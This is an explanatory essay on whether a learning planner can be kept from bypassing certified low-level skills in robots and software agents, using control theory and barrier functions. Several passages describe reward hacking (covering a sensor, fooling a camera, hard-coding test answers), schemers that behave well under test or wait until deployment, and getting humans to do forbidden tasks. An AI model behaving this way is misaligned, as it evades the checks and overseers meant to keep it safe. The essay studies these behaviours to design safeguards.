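# Can a learning planner use low-level skills safely without being able to bypass them?

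## A planner, its skills and the interface between them

Hierarchical control means building a robot or a software agent in layers. A slow upper layer decides what to do, and faster lower layers do it. In many current systems, the upper layer is a planner that learns from examples or from trial and error. It chooses among skills, which are ready-made controllers or tools that each carry out one kind of action, such as opening a door or sending a message. The interface consists of all the signals that pass between the planner and its skills, and the limits that engineers have placed on those signals.

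Engineers can test a single skill thoroughly, but a learning planner is harder to verify because its behaviour comes from training and may change with further training. Placing well-tested skills between the planner and the motors might therefore keep the whole system within safe limits, whatever the planner has learned to do. This protection fails if the planner can bypass the skills, either by reaching the motors some other way or by using the skills to produce behaviour that nobody certified.

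### States, actions and skills

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through numerical feedback. At each tick of a clock the agent observes the state, meaning the situation as it stands, and picks an action. One tick later the environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. A policy is the rule for choosing: it gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

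$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Safety enters this sum only if somebody writes it into the reward.

In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), every action lasts one time step, which suits brief movements better than longer tasks such as a trip to the pharmacy. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, added longer-lasting actions called options. An option has three parts: an initiation set $I$, the states in which it may start; a policy $\pi$, which picks the actions while it runs; and a termination condition $\beta$, which gives the probability of ending in each state it reaches. Their example is opening a door. The option is available only where there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it ends when the door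 is open. The planner has its own policy, which picks options instead of single actions and chooses again each time an option ends.

The definition of an option also covers a single motor command, which counts as an option that lasts exactly one tick. A planner that chooses among options can therefore have raw motor control unless the designers exclude those commands from its choices. Sutton and colleagues also showed that a planner can do better by interrupting an option midway when a better choice turns up, but this moves part of the decision about when a skill ends from the skill to the planner.

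### A hospital robot and a software assistant

Consider a robot that carries trays around a hospital. It has four skills, each of which fits the definition of an option.

| Skill | May start when | What it does | Ends when | The planner sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a point | the robot is upright and its wheels are free | steers towards the point, around obstacles | it arrives or runs out of time | destination, speed |
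| Open a door | a closed door is within reach | grips the handle, turns it and pushes | the door is open or the handle sticks | which door, grip force |
| Pick up a tray | a tray is within reach | closes the gripper and lifts | the tray is up or has slipped | which tray, grip force |
| Stop | always | brakes and holds position | the planner picks another skill | nothing |

The second example is a software assistant that runs on a language model and has two tools, one that reads a file and one that sends a message. The planner supplies a file name to the first, and a recipient and a text to the second. The text is a parameter just as speed is, but it can vary far more. An engineer can cap a speed at one metre per second, but there is no equally simple way to limit the content of a message.

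In both systems the planner has two kinds of influence. Selection is its choice of which skill runs, when, and in what order. Modulation is its setting of the skill's adjustable parameters. Masson, Ranchod and Konidaris (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions*, wrote the combination as a pair $(a, x)$, where $a$ is a choice from a finite list and $x$ is a vector of numbers that belongs to that choice. The planner's policy then splits into two factors,

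$\pi(a, x \mid s) = \pi^d(a \mid s)\,\pi^a(x \mid s)$

first the probability of the skill, then the probability of its settings. In their simulated football game a striker could kick the ball to a position or shoot at a chosen point on the goal line. A learner that could only select, with the settings fixed at their starting values, scored on roughly 20% of attempts. When the same kind of learner also tuned the settings, it reached about 35%. Designers give planners adjustable parameters because parameters are worth having, and any proposal to take them away has to reckon with that loss.

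### One decision, many control steps

The planner makes decisions less often than its skills do. The Stanford CS 224R lecture *Hierarchy in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual loop, in which the upper policy observes the scene and issues a goal, the lower policy acts on that goal repeatedly with fresh observations, and eventually the upper policy issues another. In the humanoid robots of *OpenHLM* (2026), the upper policy typically sends a command 10 times a second, a learned controller turns it into target joint positions 50 times a second, and a simple feedback controller below it moves the joints towards those targets. The ratio can be much larger for the hospital robot. If it drives 20 metres down a corridor at one metre per second, and its driving skill corrects the steering 50 times a second, one planner decision covers 1,000 control steps.

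The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* (artint.info) describes a delivery robot of almost the same kind. Its top layer holds a list of named rooms, looks up the coordinates of the next one and sends them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer heads for those coordinates and turns left whenever a whisker on the front of the robot touches something. The bottom layer sets the steering angle. The top layer receives only one signal in return, which is whether the robot has arrived. Having no information about obstacles keeps the top layer simple, but it also means that the layer could not take them into account if it needed to.

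Designers must also decide when the planner chooses again. It can wait until the skill finishes, but a wrong estimate of when that happens can leave the agent stuck permanently. It can also choose after a fixed number of steps, but then a badly chosen subtask runs until the interval ends, as Stanford CS 224R notes. A shorter interval limits that damage and gives the planner finer control over what the skills do.

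### Why engineers divide the work

The main reason to separate a planner from its skills is that long tasks are hard to learn. A robot baking a cheesecake passes through a vast number of states and can err or get stuck in each, while taking one step towards the kitchen door is easy. If the planner explores by trying out skills instead of joint movements, far more of its attempts make progress. The separation also helps with speed, because slow deliberation about rooms and errands can't handle an obstacle that the robot must react to in a fraction of a second.

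Reuse and testing matter more for safety. A driving skill that works in one hospital can serve many errands there and may also work in the next hospital. Its makers can test it once, alone, before any planner exists. But the skill also needs testing on the commands it will actually receive, and those depend on a planner that has not been trained yet. According to Stanford CS 224R, engineers can build the two layers separately, but at least one of them should afterwards adapt to the other's deficiencies. If the planner adapts, it learns where its skills are deficient.

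The layered design also may not perform better. A single policy can write out its next subgoal as text and then act on it, benefiting from the same training signal, though this may require too much computation at 50 decisions a second. The lecture reports no conclusive comparison between that approach and two separate policies. The case for the boundary therefore rests partly on its benefits for testing and safety, which depend on how firm it is.

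### Acting through the lower layer, or in its place

Chemical engineers have long stacked controllers in an arrangement called cascade control. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cascade and Feedforward Control Schemes* (2006) describes a heat exchanger in which hot oil warms a stream of feed. The outer controller measures the feed's temperature and sends a target oil flow rate, or set point, to an inner controller, which measures the flow and moves the oil valve to match. The outer controller can act only through the inner one. If the oil pressure drops, the inner controller opens the valve further before the feed has time to cool. Engineers tune the inner loop first, and it must be faster than the outer loop, a requirement that *Cascade Control*, a chapter of an instrumentation textbook, calls non-negotiable.

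Even here the outer controller can do harm. The roots of

$1 + G_{L2}(s) + G_{L1}(s) = 0$

decide whether the combined system settles down or swings ever more wildly. $G_{L2}$ describes the response around the inner loop. $G_{L1}$ describes the response around the outer loop, and it contains both controllers. A badly tuned outer controller can therefore destabilise the plant through an inner controller that works perfectly well by itself, using nothing except set points.

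*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) proposed the subsumption architecture, in which a higher layer can take over the role of a lower one. Brooks built the bottom layer first, debugged it and then never altered it. That layer used sonar to move the robot away from approaching objects and halt it before a collision. The next layer made the robot wander, giving it a new heading about every ten seconds. It did this through suppression. A wire from the upper layer ended at an input of the lower one, and a signal on that wire replaced the input's usual message for a set time. A related mechanism, inhibition, blocked a module's output without replacing it.

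The lower layer keeps running when it is suppressed, but its output may no longer reach the wheels. This did little harm in Brooks's robot because he chose carefully which signals could be suppressed. The wandering layer replaced the command to turn away from obstacles with a heading that already accounted for them, and the separate halt signal stayed connected. But the architecture did not require these choices. A designer could also have allowed the halt signal to be suppressed, and a planner that learned to suppress it could have driven into a wall even though the collision detector was working correctly.

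Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes how roboticists moved away from subsumption. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so engineers could not design the layers independently and a small change at the bottom forced a redesign of the whole. Hartley added that "sometimes the low level should override higher levels", which was hard to arrange naturally in subsumption. In two robots from around 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their results. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, whereas Herbert, the most ambitious subsumption robot, had no recorded flawless run. Gat designed one of the rival architectures and concedes that Herbert's job was much harder, so the comparison is weak evidence about reliability. The objection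 about independent design is stronger, and it also matters for safety, because tests of a lower layer apply to the finished system only if the layer above doesn't interfere with its internal workings.

In the designs that followed, a middle component called the sequencer chose which behaviour ran (selection) and supplied its parameters (modulation).

### A learned controller with a narrow command

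The skills in those robots were hand-written. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers*, trained the lower layer as well. Their low-level network computes motor commands from two inputs:

$(\mu, \sigma) = F_L(o^P, c), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$

Here $o^P$ is what the body senses of itself, such as joint angles, velocities and contact, and $c$ is the command from the planner. The network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws the motor action $a$ from it. The command is a vector of ten numbers, renewed every ten time steps. It is called a latent command because it has no fixed human meaning, and training determines its effects.

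The team first trained both layers together on an easy task, such as moving to a nearby target. They then discarded the upper layer, froze the lower one and trained a new upper layer for each harder task. If the lower network had learned how much random noise to add to its movements, they retrained only the final part that set the noise.

The experiments used three simulated bodies. A six-link snake learned to find a target it could see only when facing it, and to swim through a canyon, while a single network trained from scratch learned neither task. A four-legged walker learned to push a ball into a goal with no reward until the ball went in, and training from scratch failed here too. A humanoid with 21 actuators learned to walk a slalom between gates, though only some of the trained lower layers worked well for this task. Random motor commands barely moved the snake, but random latent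 commands to the lower layer made it swim, which shows how much that layer contributes. With random latent commands, the humanoid typically walked for hundreds of steps before it fell. Stronger noise made its paths more varied and its falls more frequent.

Heess and colleagues called the ten-number command a bottleneck, but it contains more numbers than the snake's five motor dimensions or the four-legged walker's eight. The command limits the planner because it changes only once every ten motor commands and because a frozen network sits between it and the joints. Experiments are needed to show how much a planner can still do under these limits.

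The other half of the design is information hiding. The lower layer receives no information about its position, its heading in the world or the task. This keeps it general enough to reuse, but it also means the layer cannot reject a command that leads off a ledge, because it cannot sense the ledge. Brooks, by contrast, gave his lowest layer sonar so that it could avoid obstacles without help. A controller that senses only its own body can at best keep its balance, so the planner must handle avoiding people.

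### Planners and skills in 2026

One common planner today is a language model that calls skills by name. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) traces this approach back to SayCan, in which a language model chose from a fixed set of trained skills. SayCan weighed each skill's relevance to the instruction against a learned estimate of whether the skill could succeed at that moment. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that SayCan could not do a task whose skill was missing from the library. Skill calls in newer systems look much like the hospital robot's table. In *HoloAgent-0* (2026), each skill declares its parameters, starting conditions and expected effects, and the language model never issues low-level commands. *FEIJOA* (2026) attaches similar conditions to navigating, picking, placing, pushing and wiping. In *FRAMES* (2026), the planner proposes a skill with initial settings, and a later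 step uses past runs to revise only the settings that the skill's definition allows it to change.

Robots and software assistants are also merging. The planner in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) emits only structured calls, which can pick up an object, search the web, switch on lights or speak to the user. A learned policy moves the arm, while conventional route-following moves the base. The planner uses the same kind of call for every skill, although the evidence that each skill behaves as described varies a good deal.

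Some language models now write skills as programs, as well as calling existing ones. These programs can contain loops, conditions and numerical settings that a fixed menu would not offer, and the system can store them in its library for later use. When the planner writes a skill, the only boundary left between the two is a test that the skill must pass before it enters the library. *Towards Agentic Robots* lists systems that require such a test, in one case on the robot itself.

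The other common planner is a learned policy that steers a whole-body controller, following Heess and colleagues. *HUMANO* (2026) describes this split as the usual design for humanoids that walk and handle objects, and names one system, DPC, that predicts joint positions directly, with no separate learned controller beneath it. *LocoManiLab* (2026) connects policies to five controllers, whose inputs range from base and arm targets to learned motion tokens. An engineer can read and cap the targets but not the tokens.

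Systems commonly freeze the lower layer but differ in what they let the upper layer send it. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes the upper policy as code over an unmodified controller. The stated objective is to maximize expected task success, with no separate term for the controller's limits. *HLO-AMP* (2026) passes every command from the upper policy through a fixed transformation designed to keep the controller's inputs within the range used in training. This limit applies whatever the upper policy has learned, but it does not guarantee safety, because a humanoid can walk into a bed while following familiar commands.

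## What counts as bypassing the lower layer

Engineers who test a skill produce a certificate, even if they don't call it that. It consists of the conditions they tested (starting states, parameter values, working sensors) and the behaviour they established under those conditions. For example, the hospital robot's driving skill might have a certificate that on level floors, at speeds up to one metre per second, the robot touches no obstacle its sensor can detect. We can use certificates to define exactly how a planner can bypass its skills.

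Direct bypass occurs when the planner produces an effect without using any skill. For example, a planner that can write to the motor controller's memory can turn the wheels without calling the driving skill.

In indirect bypass, every command runs through a skill, but the commands' order, timing or settings produce behaviour that no certificate covers.

Misuse is harm that occurs while every skill stays within its certified behaviour, because the safety specification (the written account of what the system must avoid) left that harm out. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term for a human user who sets an AI system to do harm, but here it requires no bad intent.

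Each of these needs a different repair. Engineers have to close the path that allows direct bypass. Mediation means that every path to the world passes through a checked component. To prevent indirect bypass, engineers can restrict the order, timing and settings of commands, or extend the certificates to cover combinations of skills. Neither repair helps against misuse, because the system is already obeying its specification. Treating misuse as bypass would only enforce a faulty specification more strictly, so engineers have to change the specification itself.

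A planner can bypass the lower layer without causing harm. A robot that leaves its certified conditions loses its guarantee even if it hits nothing. If a skill fails inside those conditions, the certificate was wrong, and the fault is in the skill whichever planner uses it.

### Five cases with the hospital robot

Suppose a robot may not carry controlled drugs but has a skill for speaking aloud. The planner asks a passing nurse to take a box of morphine to another ward, and she does. The planner has got around the rule against carrying, but this is misuse rather than bypass, because the request went through the speaking skill, which worked as tested, and the nurse is part of the world that the skills act on. Removing the robot's voice would prevent such requests, but it would also stop the robot from warning people in a corridor. A better repair is to have the rule restrict moving the drugs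 rather than what the gripper may carry, so that asking someone else to move them also breaks it. If the planner had reached the nurse through a status screen that nobody had listed as a skill, the same request would be direct bypass.

People sometimes comply with such requests. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot outside locked Harvard dormitories, where a hidden operator had it ask passers-by to let it in. Three of 16 people who were alone helped, as did 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and said it was making a delivery, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in, despite signs at the doors against admitting strangers. The samples are small, but a hospital robot carrying a tray looks similarly legitimate. Software planners can also pay people for help. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*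 describes a site with more than 11,000 job ads where AI agents hire people, and an agent that paid someone to deliver beer to a convention.

Fast alternation between two skills is indirect bypass. Imagine that the robot has two driving skills, one that passes obstacles on the left and one that passes them on the right, and that a bed stands in the middle of the corridor. Either skill would get past it. If the planner switches between them quickly enough, the robot's velocity is approximately

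$\dot{x} = \lambda f_1(x) + (1-\lambda) f_2(x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the velocities under the two skills and $\lambda$ is the share of time that the first one runs. *Optimal switching control design for polynomial systems* (2013) describes this blending for switched systems in general, and *On Switching Stabilizability for Continuous-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2015) uses a result known as the chattering lemma, by which fast enough switching follows the blended path as closely as anyone likes. Say that both skills move the robot forward at 1 metre per second, one drifting left at 0.5 and the other right at 0.5. With equal shares the drifts cancel and the robot heads straight for the bed. Ten switches a second are enough for this, since the robot then strays only about 5 centimetres to the side before it comes back.

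Whether alternating between skills counts as a bypass depends on what the certificates assumed. If the makers tested each skill only from start to finish, the certificates don't cover alternation. If they had proved that each skill avoids the bed from every state in which it may start, however briefly it runs, the robot could hit the bed only if a proof were wrong. Whether such a proof exists depends on the mathematics of sequences.

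The jammed door is harder to classify. The planner orders the door skill to push with the maximum permitted force, and the door breaks. If the makers certified the skill only for doors in working order, this is indirect bypass, because the planner used the skill outside its conditions. But in the hospital robot's table, the skill is allowed to start whenever a closed door is within reach, and that includes a jammed one. The force was also within its limit, so everything that happened was permitted and the case is misuse. The specification needs a clause about damage to doors or a force limit that falls when a door resists. Shah and colleagues have a similar example, in which an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They class it as a mistake because of what the agent did not know. Here, breaking the door would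 count as misuse whether the planner did it on purpose or in ignorance, because the repair to the specification is the same.

In the next case, the robot drives into some hanging curtains until one covers its distance sensor, and then keeps driving. This is indirect rather than direct bypass, even though the planner has disabled a safety device, because every command still reached the wheels through the driving skill. The skill is now running without the working sensor that its certificate depends on. Closing other paths to the motors would not prevent this.

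The same assumption is common in control theory. A control barrier function is a formula that measures how far a system is from danger, and a safety filter can use it to correct commands before the system gets there. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that classical filters of this type implicitly assume full perception of the surroundings. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) shows that at a blind crossing, a robot that avoids only the vehicles it has detected can reach a state where no permitted command prevents a collision once a hidden vehicle appears. One fix is to make visibility a condition of safety. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a paper on exploring robots, counts a state as safe only if the robot can still turn its sensor towards the unknown region ahead and keep one worst-case braking distance in reserve. A similar rule would stop the hospital robot before it entered the curtains,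 if the engineers had modelled how a curtain blocks the view.

Finally, suppose the planner has a tool that installs new skills. It writes a program that drives the motors, installs it under the name "drive quickly" and calls it. If nobody else has checked the program, this is direct bypass, because the definition must count only skills that somebody other than the planner has certified. Otherwise the planner could turn any raw motor command into a skill by naming it, and direct bypass would be impossible by definition. If the new program can only call the old skills in a new order, it can produce at most indirect bypass. If every new skill must pass a test that the planner cannot alter, installing one is not bypass, but the guarantee then depends on the quality of the test.

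That test may have to be applied to many skills. In *InnateCoder*, a foundation model supplies skills as small programs, and the learning agent can draw on thousands of them, while earlier methods used hundreds at most. The lower layer can also change without an installation tool. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents in which a slow, deliberate system plans, and a fast, intuitive one is then retrained to carry out similar tasks without planning. If the fast system holds the skills, each retraining voids their certificates.

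### Two standards of safety

A claim that the hospital robot is safe can mean two quite different things. The stronger claim is a worst-case guarantee: for every planner, every reachable state lies in the safe set. In symbols,

$\forall \pi: \quad \mathrm{Reach}(\pi) \subseteq S$

where $\pi$ is a planner, $\mathrm{Reach}(\pi)$ contains every state the system can enter from its permitted starting states while that planner is in charge, and $S$ is the safe set. "Every planner" sounds like an impossible thing to check. But if there is no direct bypass, the lower layer receives nothing from the planner except commands, so it is enough to check every sequence of commands that the interface accepts.

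The weaker claim concerns one trained planner $\hat\pi$ on some range of tasks $D$:

$\Pr\left(s_t \in S \text{ throughout the run} \mid \hat\pi, D\right) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$

Engineers support it by running that planner many times and counting failures.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a theorem of the stronger sort. They define a failure set of states that must never occur, and let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states in which a controller can keep the system forever without failure. A perfect filter passes every action that is certain to keep the system in $\Omega^*$ and replaces every other action with one that is. If the system starts in $\Omega^*$, it therefore stays there whatever the policy proposes. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so the result holds for any sequence of policies a learning algorithm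 produces, including the bad ones early in training. It does depend on the filter's model of the physics being correct, and it covers only the harms in the failure set, so a robot under such a filter could still ask for the morphine if that harm was left out of the set.

Oh and colleagues contrast this with the usual constrained form of reinforcement learning, which limits the expected harm from failures. An occasional run can still end in catastrophe even when that limit is met.

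*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) reports tests of trained robot policies with and without a filter that looks ahead in an exact simulator. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In one set of 200 paired runs, the share rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, as the filter made 50 unsafe runs safe and 3 safe runs unsafe. These gains are large, but they were measured only for those policies on those tasks. A different policy might spend far more time in situations that the filter handles badly.

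A system can pass every test of its trained planner and still have no worst-case guarantee. Suppose the hospital robot's sensor detects obstacles up to 1 metre ahead and its brakes slow it by 1.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 1.5)$, which is 0.33 metres at 1 metre per second and 1.33 metres, beyond the sensor's range, at 2 metres per second. The makers certified the driving skill up to 1 metre per second, but the interface accepts anything up to 2. During training the planner lost reward for spilled soup, so it learned never to request more than 1 metre per second. The robot then completes 10,000 test errands without a collision, which puts the collision rate below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, if the errands are independent and typical.

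Then the kitchen buys trays with lids. Because the soup no longer spills, further training makes the planner choose higher speeds, and the robot can't stop in time for a wheelchair that it detects 1 metre away, even though no skill has changed. The worst-case claim was false from the start, because a planner could always request 2 metres per second. A cap of 1 metre per second at the interface would have kept every planner within the certificate.

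The tests missed this because the trained planner was compensating for a weakness in the lower layer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a high-level policy can hide bugs in low-level controllers by learning odd ways around them, and recommends testing the skills independently.

### Mistaken, reward-seeking and adversarial planners

Which standard a designer needs depends on why the planner might send a dangerous command.

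A mistaken planner does harm because there is something it doesn't know. It would have left the door alone if it had known that the hinges were weak. Shah and colleagues hold that ordinary safety engineering, especially testing, works well when there is no adversary. A mistaken planner doesn't search for the rare command that causes a disaster, so the risk depends on how often such commands come up in normal work, which many realistic trials can measure. Evidence about the trained planner is the right standard here, as long as the hospital resembles the tests.

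A reward-seeking planner aims for a high score regardless of how it gets one. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines the classic case as an AI that chooses whatever leads to higher reward on the current training episode. If the hospital robot loses points for each obstacle that its sensor reports at close range, covering the sensor avoids the penalty, and the planner can learn to do this in training without any malice. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) cites a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), simulated agents solved a task called DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs, but in only 2 of 80 when they had an action that let them tamper with their own reward.

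Designers can still learn something from testing such a planner. Redwood Research expects reward-seekers to be noticeable at first, because they care about the current episode and have little reason to wait for a better moment. Its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that current AIs already take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. But the evidence goes out of date whenever the reward changes or training continues, and training against the visible signs may produce a planner that conceals them. Training also pushes the planner towards any gap in the interface that increases its reward. It is hard to name a harm that could never earn reward, so a designer who lets the planner keep learning needs the worst-case guarantee for nearly every harm.

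An adversarial planner pursues an outcome that its designers want to prevent. Redwood Research's "classic schemer" is the extreme version, an intelligent adversary whose goals require control of the whole world's resources. Good test results are very weak evidence about such a planner, since it has a reason to behave well in tests. Osogami notes that an agent might recognise a test environment, or act harmlessly until a set date by which it will be in use. The rarity of dangerous command sequences doesn't help either. If one sequence in a million defeats the skills, a planner that chose at random would need about a million attempts on average, while a capable adversary might find it on the first. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* rejects the argument from rarity for this reason and calls for systems that people can strongly argue are infallible, a demand that only the worst-case guarantee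 meets.

### Is the worst case too strict?

Most of the planners included in "every planner" will never exist. No hospital will train one that tries to ram beds, and a team that designs against it may end up with a slow, overly cautious robot or no robot. Shah and colleagues reject the extreme form of this demand in their own field. Because they expect AI capabilities to grow without sudden large jumps, they say their approach need only withstand systems that could plausibly appear over the next several steps of scale, not arbitrarily capable ones.

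Part of the reply comes from cryptography. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives the hypothetical example of a cryptographer who is told that assuming an eavesdropper on every message is too pessimistic. The cryptographer agrees that there usually isn't one, but answers that the assumption is simple to work with and that a method that works under it also works in every easier situation. The same reasoning applies to planners. A learned planner is the hardest part of the system to describe, and a proof that covers every planner doesn't require describing any of them. The proof also still holds after retraining, whereas the evidence from the 10,000 errands did not.

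The objection that a strict filter makes a planner timid is partly right. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained under a perfect filter can come as close as desired to the best performance of any safe policy, so in principle a strict filter sacrifices only what unsafe behaviour would have gained. In practice, perfect filters are rare. Oh and colleagues note that the exact method for computing one does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, and their test robot has more than 40 observation dimensions. They had no violations in two tasks with a filter that simulated each action followed by an emergency stop, because a stopped car is known to be safe in those tasks. A purely learned filter allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. *FAITH* (2026), which trains a filter for high-dimensional systems, likewise states that its safety lemma does not guarantee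 that the deployed controller is safe, because the learned filter only approximates the ideal one.

The objection is therefore strongest where nobody can build the proof, and there it is sensible to choose a standard for each harm separately. Collisions in a corridor depend on speeds, distances and brakes, which engineers can bound for every planner. They can't bound what a nurse will do when a robot asks her a favour, so for that harm the hospital has to rely on tests of the planner it actually has, a narrow list of permitted sentences, and staff who know they can refuse.

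## Selection: why safe skills can be unsafe in sequence

The hospital robot drove into a bed by alternating between two skills, without changing any parameters. Choosing which skill ran, and for how long, was enough to cause the collision. Control theorists study this problem as switched systems, which jump between several fixed rules of motion. Their results show when a set of skills is safe in every order, and what engineers can restrict when it isn't.

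### Two skills that are safe alone

Let a system's state be two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that measure two errors. The system is safe as long as neither number exceeds 2 in size. Two skills change the state, one step at a time:

$A: (x, y) \mapsto (2y, 0) \qquad\qquad B: (x, y) \mapsto (0, 2x)$

Skill A replaces $x$ with $2y$ and sets $y$ to 0. Skill B does the same with $x$ and $y$ swapped. Suppose engineers test each skill by itself from every state in the unit box, where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. One step of A gives $(2y, 0)$, which is within the limit, and a second step gives $(0, 0)$. B behaves the same way, so both skills pass.

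A planner that alternates between the skills gets a very different result from one that holds each skill for two steps:

| Step | Alternating | Holding each skill for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | A gives (2, 0) | A gives (2, 0) |
| 2 | B gives (0, 4) | A gives (0, 0) |
| 3 | A gives (8, 0) | B gives (0, 0) |
| 4 | B gives (0, 16) | B gives (0, 0) |

When the planner alternates the skills, the error doubles at every step and passes the limit at step 2. Both skills still follow their rules exactly, but B starts from (2, 0), outside the unit box. The planner has left the certified conditions just by choosing the order of the skills, which is an indirect bypass. Holding each skill for two steps restores safety from any start in the box, because the state reaches (0, 0) before the next skill begins, and neither skill can move it from there.

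Testing every pair of skills would have caught this fault, but some faults need three or more commands in the right order. *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions* (Anand, Jungers and colleagues, 2025) shows how to build a system that becomes unsafe only when its skills run in one chosen order. For the order 1, 2, 1, the state consists of four numbers and starts no more than 1/8 from zero. Each correct command doubles one number and moves it to the next place, so the three commands turn 1/8 into 1/4, then 1/2, then 1, where the unsafe region begins. Any other three commands leave the state at zero. Each skill would pass a test by itself, and so would every pair, because no pair moves the state further than 1/2 from zero. Engineers can't test every order either, because 20 choices among the hospital robot's four skills allow about a trillion sequences.

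### One safe region for all the skills

Engineers don't need to test orders if they can find one invariant set that all the skills share. Every skill, started anywhere in the set, must lead to a state that is still in the set, and then no order of skills can lead out of it. A common barrier function proves this. It is a formula $B$ that gives each state $s$ a number, subject to three conditions:

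- $B(s) \le 0$ for every starting state
- $B(s) > 0$ for every unsafe state
- $B(f_\sigma(s)) \le B(s)$ for every state $s$ and every skill $\sigma$

Here $f_\sigma(s)$ is the state that skill $\sigma$ produces from $s$. The number starts at zero or below, and no skill can raise it. Since it is positive in every unsafe state, the system never reaches one. This holds whichever skills the planner chooses, so it is a worst-case guarantee.

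The two doubling skills have no common barrier because alternating them is dangerous. Without the doubling, A sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, 0)$ and B sends it to $(0, x)$. Neither skill can then increase the larger of the two errors, so the function $B(x, y) = \max(|x|, |y|) - 1$ is a common barrier, and running the skills in any order keeps the state inside the unit box.

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to learned skills for simulated cars. Each skill is an option with a time limit, and all the skills must satisfy the same barrier constraints against nearby vehicles. A learned planner can therefore pick any skill without weakening the safety proof. In experiments, the method achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%. The rates can fall below 100% because the proof applies only while the cars satisfy the constraints, and because the road tests also counted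 leaving the road as a failure.

A shared region limits what individual skills can do, because each skill must be able to take over safely from any state in which another leaves the robot. If one of the hospital robot's driving skills brakes gently to protect a tray of soup, every other driving skill must keep to speeds at which gentle braking is enough to stop safely.

### When the search for a common barrier fails

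Engineers usually search for barriers by computer, and only among formulas of a limited shape. Quadratic formulas are a common choice, and the region that such a barrier encloses is typically an ellipse. In the earlier example of two skills without the doubling, the state never leaves the unit box, so every order is safe if the system becomes unsafe only when either error exceeds 1.2. But an ellipse that contains all four corners of the box must extend to at least 1.41 in one direction or the other, into the unsafe region. A search among quadratic formulas therefore finds no barrier, even though the system is safe.

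A system that is safe in whatever order its skills run always has a common barrier. One such barrier is 0 at every state the skills can reach from the permitted starting states and 1 at all others. But it may be impossible to calculate which states are reachable, so a failed search for a barrier of a chosen form does not show that the system is unsafe.

Path-complete barrier functions give the search more room by using several formulas at once. Engineers draw a graph whose nodes each have their own formula and whose arrows each carry the name of a skill. An arrow from node $v$ to node $v'$ with the label $\sigma$ imposes the condition

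$B_{v'}(f_\sigma(s)) \le B_v(s)$

for every state $s$. The graph is path-complete if the arrows can trace every finite order of skills. Whatever the planner chooses, there is then a path through the graph along which the number never rises, and the safety argument works as before. A common barrier is the simplest case, with one node and an arrow for each skill that returns to it. With more nodes, each formula can be simpler, because a single formula no longer has to fit every skill.

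If a safety check leaves out even one possible order of skills, an unsafe system can pass it. Anand and colleagues prove that for any graph that is not path-complete, some unsafe system meets all of the graph's conditions. They also give the example of a two-car convoy whose radio link sometimes fails. In one version, the cars received no control input during a failure, and simulations showed that the convoy was unsafe. After the team removed one arrow from the graph, the software still found formulas that met every remaining condition.

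They then compared a graph of two nodes with one of three nodes on 3,000 random systems, using quadratic formulas. Both graphs produced a barrier for 1,511 systems, and neither did for 1,435. Only the three-node graph produced one for the other 54. Those 54 systems were safe in every order, even though the two-node graph couldn't prove it. The 1,435 remain undecided, and some may be safe. The extra node increased the number of proofs by less than 4%, so a richer graph doesn't remove the need for a good choice of formula.

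### Limiting when skills may start and stop

When no proof covers every order of skills, engineers can forbid some orders, for example by changing which skills the planner can select in each state. In *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems*, Kamali, Berger and Sankaranarayanan (2025) require a barrier that at least one skill can keep under control at each state, instead of one that no skill can raise. From this barrier they derive a rule that gives a set of safe skills for each state. They tried the method on examples of up to six dimensions, including a voltage converter and a model of car speeds.

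For the doubling skills, the menu could offer A only when $|y| \le 1$ and B only when $|x| \le 1$. At (2, 0), the planner could then choose A but not B. It would always have at least one skill available, and neither error could exceed 2 in size. Such a menu acts as a safety filter on the choice of skills.

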